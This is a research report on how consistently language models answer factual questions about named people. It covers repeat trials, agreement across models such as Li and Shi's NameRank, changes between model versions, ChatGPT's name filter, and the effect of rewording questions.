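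In long answers such as biographies, measures of disagreement can miss false claims that follow from earlier ones. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that followed it. In four small Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, although there were almost four times as many of them. For example, once a model has written that Corvani was born in Italy, it may add an Italian education with little uncertainty. A method based on disagreement could then flag the birthplace but miss the education.

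Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement between repeated answers predicts correctness, using 50 answers to each of a set of difficult science and mathematics questions. Agreement was only weakly correlated with being right (0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect). When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement is therefore poor evidence that an answer is true, though disagreement is still a useful warning sign.

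### How often models repeat themselves on general questions

The two most systematic repeat tests don't concern people, so they give only a rough idea of how much answers about a named person vary. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked 26 open-weight models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and medicine, repeating each question ten times. They counted a model's answers to a question as consistent if at least nine of the ten were the same.

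Most of the small models (2 to 8 billion weights) were consistent on 50% to 85% of the questions at their best temperature. On the general-knowledge questions, the small models' consistency averaged 69% at a temperature of 0.3, 46% at 0.7 and 32% at 1. Three larger models, with roughly 50 to 80 billion weights, reached 96% to 99% at their best temperature and 87% to 98% at temperature 1. Pinhanez and colleagues warn that the larger models' training data may have included the test questions, which would inflate their consistency.

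In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from business research papers was true or false. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. In Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Cicek describes several hypotheses that drew five answers of "true" and five of "false".

In this study, GPT-5 mini gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8% of the hypotheses, and GPT-3.5 did so for 80.2%. SciTechDaily, a science news site, understated this consistency when it reported that ChatGPT gave consistent results in only about 73% of cases. That figure includes only the hypotheses that GPT-5 mini judged correctly all ten times, and leaves out the 13.9% that it judged wrongly all ten times.

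Even the 86.8% consistency may partly reflect a tendency to answer "true", since a model that always did so would be perfectly consistent. GPT-5 mini judged only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses correctly, so it called most of them true.

Tests show that newer models differ widely in how consistent their repeated answers are. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) gave models profiles of survey respondents and had them simulate each respondent's answers to two questions, ten times at a temperature of 0.2. It measured agreement between the repeated answers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other.

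Average accuracy can also stay steady while individual answers change. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 guessed who had written each of 1,240 Reddit comments, and repeated the task over five runs. Its accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but it gave the same name all five times for only 32.6% of the comments.

Consistency also depends on the form of the question. In Ding's tests, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time on average when it chose among four options, but only 46% of the time when the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999. The whole-number questions were competition mathematics, so difficulty may account for part of the gap. Still, a date of birth has hundreds of possible answers, so multiple-choice tests probably overstate how consistently a model would give one.

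In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models abstained if their own two answers disagreed. This test is closer to asking about people because it offered no options to choose from. The share of questions answered fell by about 29 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 37 for GPT-5, so each model must have judged its two answers to be different on roughly that share of the questions. SimpleQA is hard for both models, so these rates would be too high for famous people and could be too low for obscure ones.

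### The missing tests on named people

Very few studies from 2025 or 2026 repeat an identical question about a named person, and those that do are tiny or narrow. The three attempts to get Kalai's birthday from a model and the 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman each cover one person and one model. The larger experiments, by Manakul and colleagues and by Farquhar and colleagues, used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which developers have long since replaced. Those experiments measured how well disagreement between answers predicts errors, not how often two answers about the same person agree.

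Li and Shi's study covers far more people, but they collected only one answer from each model about each person. If a model failed to recognise someone, their data can't show whether it would fail every time or only about half the time. They average over 36 models partly because a single model's result is noisy.

Nobody therefore knows how often a current model would give Corvani the same birthplace twice, or how quickly consistency falls as people become less well known. Dates may vary more than professions, because a profession is easier to guess from context, but nobody has measured the difference on current models. Researchers also haven't established how often a model that declines to answer a question about a private person would answer it if asked again.

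Repeating a question on a chatbot's website would show how much the answers vary without identifying the cause. *Ask Again* sent repeated requests to three AI search services in July 2026, and could not determine whether the variation came from the search results, the model's sampling, the provider's own experiments or requests going to different models. A test of recall would have to switch search off, use a fixed model snapshot and report refusals separately from answers. If refusals were counted as answers, a newer model could appear more consistent about private people simply because it declines to answer more often.

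## Do different models agree about the same person?

Different models mostly agree about who is famous. They often disagree about people with a modest presence on the web. For example, one model may give an accurate summary, while another declines to answer and a third makes up a career. The largest comparison is NameRank, a score that Li and Shi built in July 2026 from the answers of 36 models working from recall.

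### Counting the models that recognise a name

Li and Shi asked every model one question about each of 4,685 people and things. The question began "Tell me what you know about", followed by the name and a short description of the person's role, employer and field. It asked for about 150 words, or the reply "unknown" if the model did not recognise the name. Twenty of the models came from Western developers and 16 from Chinese ones, and they ranged from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 to small models such as Gemma 3 4B.

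Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged each answer against a short reference text and returned yes or no. It could return yes only if the answer contained at least one fact that was true of this exact person, too specific to guess, and not already implied by the question. The judge could use any information it had to reject a claim, but it could credit one only if the reference text or its own reliable knowledge confirmed it.

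An answer about Teresa Corvani would get a yes if it mentioned her charity swim, because one good fact is enough. The same answer could also say she was born in Faenza and still get a yes.

A person's NameRank is the share of the 36 models that earn a yes, so a score of 0.40 means about 14 models.

| Group | Average score | Models out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel (physics), Turing and Fields laureates | 0.96–0.98 | 35 |
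| Named machine-learning methods | 0.92 | 33 |
| Computer-science professors | 0.55 | 20 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 | 14 |
| Fellows of the Putnam mathematics competition | 0.34 | 12 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 0.12 | 4 |
| Authors listed on OpenAI's GPT-5 system card | 0.09 | 3 |
| Chinese Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 0.03 | 1 |
| Invented people and things | 0.01 | Fewer than 1 |

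An average can hide large differences within a group. Thirty-four people won silver at China's 2009 school programming olympiad. Sixteen of them were not recognised by any model, while the best known, who later had a prominent career in computer vision, was recognised by eight. Li and Shi conclude that models learn names attached to a named piece of work, and that medals and job titles alone add little recognition. For example, 8 models recognised the programmer Jiayi Weng, while 28 recognised Tianshou, the software he wrote.

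The score for invented people and things comes from 41 synthetic names. (Four invented research papers scored higher, at 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess the topic.) The low score means that the judge almost never credited a fabrication. It doesn't show whether the models declined to answer, because a made-up career and the reply "unknown" both count as zero. Some models declined often, and others never did. Across the study, about a third of the answers in which a model did not decline contained nothing the judge credited. Two models could therefore both score zero on Corvani even if one replies "unknown" and the other describes a labour economist.

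### How much depends on the model

NameRank records no disagreement when all 36 models recognise a person or when none do. Disagreement peaks when about half do. Two models picked at random get the same verdict 49% of the time if 18 of the 36 recognise the person, and 80% of the time if only 4 do. In the second case, nearly all of the agreement comes from pairs in which neither model recognises the person.

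Li and Shi found that the verdict depends far more on the person or thing in the question, which explains 56% of the variation, than on the model, which explains 9%. The 56% includes the 37% explained by the group to which the person or thing belongs.

Because about half of all verdicts were yes, the 9% share still means that a typical model's overall recognition rate is some 15 percentage points above or below the average. The 56% share for the person depends on the choice of names. Li and Shi's list runs from Nobel laureates to contestants almost nobody has written about. If everyone on the list were about equally well known, that share would be much smaller.

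Subtracting both shares from 100% leaves about 35%. Part of this must be real disagreement, in which one model has learned about a person and another has not, and the rest is noise. Li and Shi could not separate the two because they did not repeat the question, and they acknowledge that this weakens some of their comparisons.

Their check on wording allows a rough estimate. They asked all 36 models three rewordings of the question for each of 136 people and things. No wording did systematically better, and the overall recognition rate stayed between 50% and 53%. But when the same model answered two wordings about the same person, the verdicts differed in 9% to 10% of cases. Each rewording was also a new attempt, so this figure reflects random variation as well as the effect of wording.

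If a model gets a yes verdict with probability q, two tries differ with probability 2q(1 − q), and the variance of a single verdict is half of that, so the noise here has a variance of a little under 0.05. Verdicts that are yes half the time have a total variance of 0.25, so noise accounts for a little under 20% of it. In this check, the person and the model together left 36% of the variance unexplained, so roughly half of that would be noise and the other half real differences in the information particular models have about particular people.

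### What else moves the scores

Translating the question into Chinese made little difference. Li and Shi tried this with 240 names, and no group's average changed by more than 0.04.

The age of the models mattered more. Recognition of computer-science professors rose by about 0.30 for each year later that a model's training text ended. Some of the apparent disagreement between models is therefore a difference between older and newer ones, and Li and Shi warn against comparing scores across generations. The later text may not be the cause, because newer models also tend to be more capable and more likely to answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report in December 2024. Models with training text from after that date scored 0.11 higher on the report's authors than earlier models did, but 0.35 higher on comparison groups of people who were already known, so the report's publication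 gave its authors no visible advantage.

The choice of judge had a large effect on the counts. Li and Shi gave 538 of the answers to two more judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. Claude agreed with Gemini on 94% of them, but GPT-5.1 was much stricter. Gemini credited 42% of the answers about working researchers and GPT-5.1 only 18%, or about 15 models in 36 compared with six or seven. The broad order of the groups, from barely recognised to almost universally recognised, was the same under all three judges. NameRank is therefore better evidence of which groups are more widely recognised than of how many models know a given person.

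### Agreement about who is well known

The website In the Weights, which was running by June 2026, lets anyone run a similar comparison by typing in a name. The Decoder reports that two former OpenAI employees, Joey Flynn and Thomas Dimson, built it. The site asks several models who the person is and combines the results into a strength score. Mozart, Shakespeare and Taylor Swift reach the maximum of 996, and two of The Decoder's own journalists scored 175 and 262. Flynn and Dimson warn that models can invent biographical details and that typing errors and common names lower the scores.

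*Who's in the weights?*, an analysis with no named author, looked up 291 people on the site and compared 13 models' confidence about them on a scale from 0 to 100. One model's confidence averaged about 90 and another's about 18. For a Georgian judoka, some models gave an identity with high confidence and several could not identify him.

The models agreed better on the order of the people. Two models' rankings by confidence typically had a correlation of about 0.65, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation, but the smallest model's ranking barely matched the others.

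Two models can give people very different scores but rank them similarly. If one model gives three people 95, 90 and 85 and another gives them 40, 20 and 5, the rankings are identical. But a user who treats any score above 50 as recognition would conclude that all three people are recognized by the first model and none by the second.

The 291 people were not a random sample. They ranged from household names to the obscure, which makes it easier for models to agree on an order, so the correlation would probably be lower among people of similar fame. The analysis also measured only how confident the models were, not whether their answers were right.

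Li and Shi tested whether such confidence reflects what a model knows. They showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3,350 pairs of names and asked which of the two each model knew more about. The resulting rankings correlated at about 0.90 between developers. But among the names a model knew, its ranking had almost no correlation with how well it had answered questions about them. Li and Shi conclude that the models were reporting how widely known a name is, not how much they knew about the person. Their measure of answer quality rests on one answer per name, and they don't consider it a reliable scale for comparing people, so the true correlation between ranking and answer quality could be higher. In 684 pairs of an invented name and one the model knew, the models chose the invented name only once.

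### Gaps that models share

In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (2025), Liu, Elekes and colleagues tested how many of 100,000 physicists three models could recognise. (The models were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer ones have since superseded.) The researchers gave each model only a scientist's name and asked for research areas, affiliations, collaborators and main contributions. An answer counted only if it matched the person's record in OpenAlex, a public database of research. The match rate was 14.4% for Claude, 10.4% for Gemini and 3.0% for GPT-4o. They asked each question five times at a temperature of 0.3, but kept one answer and did not report how much the five differed.

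When rates are this low, simple agreement is misleading. If one model recognises 14% of physicists and another recognises an unrelated 3%, they will still agree about 84% of them, because both fail on nearly everyone. Liu and colleagues therefore used Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Even if the second model's 3% all fell within the first model's 14%, kappa would be only about 0.3. Liu and colleagues found that kappa was higher for physicists with more than 10,000 citations, so the models agreed more about the most prominent people. Gemini recognised more people than GPT-4o overall, but among highly cited male scientists, GPT-4o recognised 52% and Gemini 45%.

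The models also missed the same kinds of people. The table gives the estimated chance of recognition after adjusting for citations, publications and career stage, with the chance of having a Wikipedia page for comparison. (These estimates are far below the match rates, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

| | Men | Women | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.34% | 1.52% | 3.28% | 0.78% |
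| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.16% | 0.59% | 1.64% | 0.65% |
| GPT-4o | 0.69% | 0.45% | 1.02% | 0.31% |
| Wikipedia | 1.07% | 1.12% | 1.63% | 0.60% |

Wikipedia has a similar gap by region but no significant gap by gender, so its coverage can't explain why all three models recognised women less often. The scoring may have contributed, because Liu and colleagues rejected any answer that got the person's gender wrong. A model that described a woman's research correctly but called her "he" would have been counted as not recognising her.

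Li and Shi found similar differences in newer models. Computer-science professors with typically male first names scored 0.085 higher than those with typically female ones, a difference of about three models in 36. Professors at American universities averaged 0.64 and those at Chinese universities 0.33, though only eight of the professors worked in China. If several models all fail to recognise a woman who does physics in Asia, their agreement is poor evidence that she has done little.

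Liu and colleagues also looked for a common source of the models' information. All three models were more likely to recognise physicists who had a Wikipedia page. The researchers then found 53 physicists whose pages appeared between October 2023, when Claude 3's training text ended, and April 2024, when Claude 3.5's ended. Claude's chance of recognising them was 27 percentage points higher, plus or minus about 10, than for comparable physicists. The pages may not account for the whole difference, because people who get a Wikipedia page may also be getting other attention at the time.

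### Six answers about one man

*What six AI models do and don't know about me* (Bownds, 2026) is a very small comparison of what models say about a person, which recognition scores don't capture. Deric Bownds, a retired biologist who writes a blog, asked DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity, Gemini and ChatGPT what they could tell him about Deric Bownds, and later added Claude.

The first five all got the outline of his career right, including his laboratory's work on vision at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and his 1999 book *The Biology of Mind*, but they differed widely beyond that. About a third of DeepSeek's answer was invented. It named the wrong animal as the one his laboratory studied and credited him with a nonexistent 2022 book whose title and thesis fit his real ideas. Perplexity made few definite claims and raised a possible confusion with someone called Bowden. Only ChatGPT gave his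 full legal name, date and place of birth, degrees and family history, all correct. Bownds writes that he might have taken these details for inventions, because ChatGPT's answer was indistinguishable in style from DeepSeek's.

The comparison covers one person, with one query to each system, and Bownds wrote the post with help from Claude. The systems also had different access to the web. Grok and Gemini searched it. Bownds used private browsing for three of the first five systems to encourage answers from recall, but private browsing doesn't turn off a chatbot's search. He attributes ChatGPT's details to recall, though it could have found at least some of them online, where he has published a good deal about himself.

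Grok and Gemini both gave 2001 as the year Bownds retired, and both drew on the same secondary web page. The year was correct and also appeared on his own site. Bownds argues that agreement between models shows that they share sources, not that they are right. His own results give slight support for trusting agreement, though, since the outline on which all the systems agreed was accurate.

### Is agreement corroboration?

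When two models give the same answer about a person, their agreement is stronger evidence if neither got the answer from the other or from a shared source, as with two witnesses. Suppose that two models each give a person's correct birthplace 40% of the time, and that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of 100 towns. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 16% of cases and both name the same wrong town in 0.36%, so a shared answer is right about 98% of the time.

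Tests on other subjects show that different models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If the two models in the example named the same town in 87% of the cases where both were wrong, they would share a wrong answer in 31% of all cases. An answer they agreed on would then be right only 34% of the time, less often than one model's answer alone.

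In the same test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, fewer than the best single model, which got 90.5%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined which models make the same mistakes. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. Random choice would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across developers, so asking the best model from each of three companies provides less independent evidence than it seems to. Ding found that Claude models repeated confident errors made by other developers' models more often than chance would explain.

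Multiple-choice questions exaggerate how often models share errors, because there are few wrong options. A biography has no list of options, but models can still invent the same thing. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied cases where models writing code in the programming language Rust referred to components that do not exist. Of the invented modules, 55% came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other inventions. The paper suggests that the shared inventions come from gaps in the training text common to the models.

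Agreement between models is therefore stronger evidence for some details than for others. If ten models give Italy as Corvani's birthplace, they may all be guessing from her surname, in which case the tenth answer adds almost nothing to the first. Two models guessing a date of birth at random would match on the day of the year only about once in 365 tries, so agreement on a full date is good evidence that the models got it from a source. But the date could belong to the ceramicist who shares her name, or come from an error that one website copied from another.

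Nobody has measured how often models agree on false details about the same private person. Li and Shi have published all their models' answers, so someone could check how often two models' invented biographies of the same person match.

Disagreement is easier to interpret. If two models give Corvani different birthplaces, at least one is wrong, and both may be. Kalai and colleagues asked three models about Kalai's dissertation, and all three gave a wrong title. But a detail can be true even if only one model gives it, as in ChatGPT's answer about Bownds. For a typical olympiad gold medallist, a majority vote would discard the few answers that contained a verified fact.

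## What changes when a model is replaced by a newer version?

Answers about a person can differ between two versions of a model as easily as between two companies' models, but the user gets less warning. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude knows that the model has changed, but a ChatGPT user may not notice when OpenAI replaces the model behind it. A developer can also keep the same weights and change something else, such as the instructions sent with each question.

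### What a developer can change

The most obvious change is the training text, which ends at a date called the model's knowledge cut-off. The model can't recall anything that appeared later. If the local newspaper runs a long profile of Corvani in 2026, a model with a 2025 cut-off can't have learned from it, while a later version might. New training text can also contain less about someone. OpenAI (2025) states in its *GPT-4.5 System Card*, a document about the model's tests and risks, that it filters its training data to reduce personal information. A stricter filter could leave the next version with less information about a private person.

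Training a model to abstain can change its answer even when its information stays the same, as the SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues suggest. Such training could replace an answer that gives Corvani a made-up career as a labour economist with "I have no reliable information about her".

A product name can also cover several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the conversation's type and complexity and what the user asks for. OpenAI trains the router continuously, partly on data about when users switch models, so a question that goes to the fast model this month could go to the reasoning model next month. Smaller versions answer once a user reaches a usage limit. Corvani could therefore get different answers on the same day without a new release.

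Programmers can avoid the router by using an API, which lets software send questions directly to a model that the programmer names. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) warns that the provider can still update the model behind some of these names without changing the name. It cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through one such name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests.

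Most chatbots put a system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally don't see, before each question. A new line telling the model not to discuss private individuals could make it refuse to give a biography it gave the day before. OpenAI lists the system prompt among the reasons GPT-4.5 might perform slightly differently in the company's products than in the published tests.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

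A developer can also place a filter between the model and the user. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that the chatbot showed the error message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Willison (2024) listed three more: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

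Two details suggest that the cause was outside the model's weights. According to Willison, the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, so only the consumer version of ChatGPT had the problem. 404 Media reported that the chat still broke when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The user had not typed the name, so the filter was probably checking the model's output as well as the question.

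Willison notes that many of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. For example, ChatGPT had made up lurid claims about Hood, an Australian mayor. But nobody could tell which David Mayer had set off the error, and a filter that matches a string of letters affects everyone with that name. According to an estimate in a news article in the AI Incident Database (2024), hundreds if not thousands of people could be called David Mayer. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

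Anyone who compared ChatGPT's answers about David Mayer before and after the filter was added would have seen a complete change, even if the model was the same, but a researcher who ran the comparison through the API would have seen no change.

### One man's biography from 33 models

In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Sweden, tested models on facts about himself. Between April 2025 and February 2026, he sent the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" to models from several developers through their APIs and counted the false facts in each reply. He can judge the replies well because he knows his own life and has no known namesakes whose details a model could have mixed in. He considers himself obscure enough to represent ordinary people, although a professional researcher leaves far more information on the web than a physiotherapist does.

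Thirteen of the 33 models in his full table made no errors. At the other extreme, OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten. Several developers have more than one model in the table, but comparing those models may not reliably show whether newer versions do better.

| Versions, older to newer | False facts | Chance of so uneven a split if the versions are equally error-prone |
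|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 0, 2, 0 | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 1, 4 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.5 | 2, 0 | 50% |
| Grok 3, Grok 4 | 4, 9 | 27% |
| o3-mini, o4-mini | 0, 7 | 2% |

Error counts rise in some newer versions and fall in others, and Monperrus collected only one answer from each model, so most of the differences could be chance. The last column shows how likely chance is to produce such differences. If the three GPT-5 versions are equally error-prone, and each of the two errors is equally likely to fall in any of the three biographies, both errors will fall in the same biography a third of the time. Under the same assumption, the five errors from the two Gemini models would split 4–1 or 5–0, in either direction, in 12 of the 32 possible arrangements.

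These calculations treat errors as independent, but one false detail often leads to others. Clustered errors produce uneven splits more often than the table suggests.

Among OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini made four errors, o3-mini made none, and o4-mini made seven. The jump from o3-mini to o4-mini is harder to attribute to chance, but it is also the largest of several differences, and the largest will look impressive even if they are all due to chance.

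Monperrus set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which makes answers more repeatable but not more representative. Telling a real change from chance would still require many answers from each version.

Monperrus counted false facts but not true ones, so a reply that states almost nothing gets the same zero as a full and accurate biography. The shortest reply, from gpt-5-nano, scored zero and was an eighth as long as the longest. Six of the 13 models without errors, including GPT-5, used the phrase "I don't have", and GPT-5 also recommended looking elsewhere for accurate information. Some of the zeros may therefore reflect partial abstention. The phrase alone doesn't prove this, since Grok 4 also used it and made nine errors.

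One model, qwen3-235b-a22b, replied that there was no widely recognised figure called Martin Monperrus. Monperrus accepts this as true but calls it a different kind of failure, and he leaves the model out of his table. The paper also has inconsistent figures. The abstract gives the number of models as 29 instead of 33, and GPT-4 has eight errors in the text but seven in the table, a discrepancy that matters because the versions of GPT-5 differ by only two errors.

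Monperrus received his doctorate in 2008, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both dated it to 2009, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro both dated it to 2007. It seems a new version can repeat an old mistake, although the matches could be coincidence because so few years are plausible. Other details changed with every model. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, o1-mini and Gemini 3 Pro each invented a different name for his research group.

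A larger version of the test would be feasible because models can do some of the marking. Given a list of known errors about Monperrus, Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5% of those that appeared in the biographies, and almost 99% of the errors it flagged were real. It could not catch errors missing from the list, so Monperrus would still have to read some of the answers himself.

### OpenAI's test of facts about people

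PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test, asks models questions about many people, all with publicly available answers. OpenAI reports how often a model is right and how often it fabricates. Both rates can rise when a model answers more questions, so they need to be read together.

The results below come from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 card of February 2025 and the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* of that April (OpenAI, 2025). The last column is the remainder of 100%, presumably mostly questions the model declined.

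| Model | Published | Right | Fabricated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | February 2025 | 28% | 52% | 20% |
| o1 | February 2025 | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| o1 | April 2025 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 16% |

GPT-4.5 gave almost three times as many right answers as GPT-4o and far fewer fabrications. But in the April results, o3's rate of right answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its rate of fabrications was 17 points higher. OpenAI attributes this to o3's tendency to make more claims overall, but says the cause needs more research. An employer who asked both models about a candidate would have received more answers from o3, and a larger share of them would have been false.

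A later model can also be smaller. OpenAI released o4-mini after o1, but o4-mini did worse on both measures. OpenAI expected this because smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to fabricate more. Corvani cannot tell from a chatbot's name whether the latest model is larger or smaller than the one it replaced.

The most surprising difference is between the two rows for o1, whose right answers fell from 55% to 47% and fabrications from 20% to 16% in less than seven weeks. OpenAI notes that it takes comparison figures from the latest versions of live models, so they can vary slightly from those it published at launch. If the remaining responses were abstentions, o1 answered 75% of the questions in the first test and 63% in the second, and was right on about three-quarters of those it answered both times. The model would then have become more reluctant to answer but stayed about as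 reliable when it did.

Other possible explanations include a change in the questions or the marking. Willison (2025) could find no published details of PersonQA beyond the scores. Without knowing the number of questions, outsiders can't calculate how much of an eight-point difference might be noise.

Nobody appears to have published comparable figures about people for the models of late 2026. Some later OpenAI results measure false claims in answers to prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%*, a trade site's summary of an OpenAI system card, reports that about 1.1% of claims were wrong for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of answers with at least one major error was 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively.

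OpenAI's error rate rises and then falls, as Monperrus's counts of 0, 2 and 0 did, but this hardly confirms his result. In a biography with 50 claims, OpenAI's rates would produce an average of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.4 false claims, differences too small to detect from one biography per version. The rates probably also understate how often the models are wrong about private people, who are unlikely to come up in many ordinary conversations.

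### Answers that change from one day to the next

Users may also notice changes between releases. In the first well-known study of such drift, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed substantially on several tasks between March and June 2023. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out that the study also had a baseline, in which asking the same version again produced a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

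Daily measurements make it easier to tell a sudden change from ordinary variation. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several chatbots score the same items every day in the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026. For most of the chatbots, scores of presidential actions given 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than scores given one day apart. For Mistral, the difference grew from 0.67 points at one day apart to about 1.0 at 25 days, mostly because its system changed once in the middle of the month.

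Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (Full Fact, October 2026) covers 22 questions, from simple factual ones to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026) gives the number of models as five. Full Fact judged the answers on accuracy, transparency, timeliness, civic responsibility and consistency, which it defined as giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings.

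Full Fact found that many answers were accurate and reliable, but models were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Chatbots also sometimes presented outdated information as current. In a biography, the equivalent error might be listing a job that someone left two years ago. The questions concerned public policy, so the findings don't measure how often these problems occur in biographies.

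An earlier Full Fact trial did include a named person. From February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about circulating claims just before it published a fact check, and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. One question was whether the British prime minister had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK. Grok correctly answered that he had not, but falsely added that Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped that claim but falsely stated that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

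Full Fact ran the trial through APIs because it could not tell which versions people were using in the apps. It chose three specific Gemini models but did not specify an exact model for ChatGPT or Grok. OpenAI objected that the trial did not reproduce the typical ChatGPT experience, and Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date. Google also said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, the chatbot consistently debunked them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact checks were already online, so the better answers could have come from a newer model, the published fact checks or both.

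## How much do the wording of the question and the form of the name matter?

"When was Teresa Corvani born?" and "What is Teresa Corvani's date of birth?" mean the same thing, but a model computes its probabilities from the exact text, so it may answer them differently. On general questions, rewording changes a sizeable minority of individual answers but barely changes a model's overall score. A model can also fail to give a fact about a person when the question uses a different form of their name, even though it gives that fact under the usual form.

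### Rewording the question

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how consistently 13 models, from small Qwen and Llama models to GPT-4.1, answered reworded questions. The questions came from two tests of facts and two of mathematics, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote several rewordings of each. Automatic checks discarded rewordings that were too similar to the original or changed its meaning. People reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the test, that both versions asked exactly the same thing.

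The models answered with sampling turned off. The researchers marked each factual answer right, wrong or not attempted, then compared the mark for the original wording with the most common mark across all the wordings.

| Model and test | Right, original wording | Right, majority of wordings | Questions whose mark changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA (facts) | 19.8% | 16.3% | 19.1% |
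| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA (facts) | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% |

The scores stay almost level because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a model gets 38 of 100 questions right. If rewording costs it 7 of those and wins it 7 others, it still scores 38, but 14 marks have changed. (Some of the changes in the table are between wrong answers and abstentions, which don't affect the number right.)

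These figures understate how often the answers change. If a model says Corvani was born in Faenza under one wording and in Bologna under another, both answers are wrong and the mark stays the same. Comparing the original only with the majority also leaves out disagreement among the rewordings. GPT-4.1 received at least two different marks on about 30% of the SimpleQA questions. Some of this variation may not come from the wording, since a model's answers can vary slightly on busy servers even with sampling off.

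Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent than smaller ones, and writing out intermediate steps also helped, but neither removed the problem.

Faghih and colleagues found that a model that answers a question incorrectly under one wording often answers it correctly under another. For some models, counting a question as correct if any wording produced the right answer would raise the score by about 30 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the model has the fact but can't reliably retrieve it. That is plausible, although each extra wording also gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

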